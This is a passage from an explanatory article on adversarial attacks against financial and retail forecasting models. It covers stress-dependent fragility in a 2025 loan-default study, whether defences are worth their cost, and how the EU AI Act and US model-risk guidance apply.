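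A tester who measures tail loss at the wrong level can miss an attack. In a single Alder shop, ordinary bad luck costs more than $107 on one day in twenty, so a false promotion that costs $117 hardly stands out. Across 50 shops with independent demand, bad luck mostly averages out. The chain loses more than about $2,600 on only one normal day in twenty, but a false promotion costs it about $5,900.

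### Why a calm test can mislead

In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025), Baviskar asks whether attacks do more harm in stressed markets. The study uses the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, to sort Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 into calm and stressed periods. It trains one boosted-tree model on 166,027 loans from calm periods and another on 100,976 from stressed ones, then attacks 2,000 test loans from each group.

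| Result of the attack | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 0.045 | 0.088 |
| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 40.5 | 38.2 |
| Rise in expected loss | 212.5% | 197.8% |
| Defaults missed, before and after | 0.9% → 2.3% | 1.6% → 5.8% |

The main finding is that AUROC fell 1.97 times as much under stress as in calm periods. However, accuracy and expected loss worsened slightly more in calm periods. Missed defaults rose more under stress, but by only about 15 loans, compared with 5 in calm periods.

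The study has other weaknesses. Both models had an AUROC of 1.0000 before the attack, which is implausible for loan defaults and suggests that the inputs included information recorded after the outcome. The stressed model also had less training data, which could explain some of its fragility. The United States had no recession in either year, and because each model was tested only on the kind of market it was trained on, the study doesn't test how a model trained in calm times performs in a crisis, which is what a bank should worry about.

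There are better reasons not to rely on a test run in a calm period. The most harmful change to a deep network's inputs can differ between an ordinary week and a holiday, and the cost of an error also changes. Suppose a shortage at rival shops raises the cost of each missing unit from $4 to $12. An attack that lowers the forecast by 20 units then costs the fresh-stock shop $42 a day instead of $23, even though the forecaster hasn't changed. Data checks can also weaken, because staff expect strange figures in a crisis and are more likely to accept them.

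Attacks can do more or less harm when conditions are difficult. The false price pattern that fooled three trading networks worked worst when the market fell sharply, whereas the attack on German factories did far more harm in winter than in summer. A tester should therefore attack the same fixed model on past periods with different conditions, such as holidays, heatwaves and supply disruptions, and report the results for each condition separately. If the records contain only two or three crises, the firm knows little about how the forecaster will behave in the next one, so it has reason to set tighter limits on automatic orders.

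### Should attacks come first?

For many firms, ordinary errors probably deserve more attention than attacks. Alder loses about $796,000 a year to ordinary forecast errors, and three false promotions would add $11,000. Reducing the standard error from 20 units to 19 would save about $40,000. Mistyped figures, broken feeds and real shocks happen without an attacker. None of the market studies discussed earlier documents a real attack with computed perturbations.

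The case for taking attacks seriously is that averages understate the harm they can do. An attacker can target the largest order of the year and push every shop's forecast in the same direction, so the errors add up instead of partly cancelling as ordinary errors do. Automation removes the buyer who might have questioned a strange order. Shared models and data feeds can spread one false input across many firms. Because the danger grows as firms automate, past losses are a poor guide to future ones.

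Both arguments support starting with controls that work against errors as well as attacks. Alder's cap would also stop an order based on a promotion entered for the wrong month. Defences that only help against computed attacks, such as adversarial training, can wait until the tests show that such attacks would cost more than the defence. A trading firm that acts within seconds on public data has reason to adopt these defences sooner than a grocer.

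### What the rules require

The most explicit legal duty is in *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. They must also make systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and control feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. The article sets no perturbation budget or pass mark. Its cybersecurity duty refers to "unauthorised third parties", so it is unclear whether it covers a supplier who is allowed to edit a promotion calendar and enters false information.

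These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring and critical infrastructure. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

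Few economic forecasters count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* examples of high-risk systems include those that score a person's creditworthiness for a consumer loan or mortgage and those that predict a group's medical costs to set health insurance premiums. The examples exclude systems that only monitor credit exposure after a bank has lent the money.

For energy and water, whether a system is high-risk depends on whether it has a direct safety function. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples exclude forecasts of energy demand and grid imbalances from the high-risk category, although they accept that a malfunction in imbalance forecasting could mislead market players and affect the grid's stability. They classify a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as high-risk. The examples accompany the Commission's *Draft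 Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

In April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk that both credit studies cite. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, covers quantitative models that turn input data into estimates, so it covers a bank's ordinary deep forecasters. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. It excludes generative AI, so it probably also excludes forecasters that use a language model to read the news.

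Several of the guidance's recommendations fit the acceptance procedure, although it never mentions adversarial attacks. It advises banks to compare models with alternatives, check forecasts against outcomes, and validate models they buy from vendors. If a bank must use a model before validating it, the guidance suggests limiting that use. It also recommends that banks consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same data or methods. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

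NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning provides a common vocabulary for attacks and defences, but its use is voluntary. Neither Article 15 nor the US bank guidance covers a retailer's ordinary demand forecaster, so any obligation to test it for attacks would have to come from elsewhere, such as a contract with a customer or insurer.
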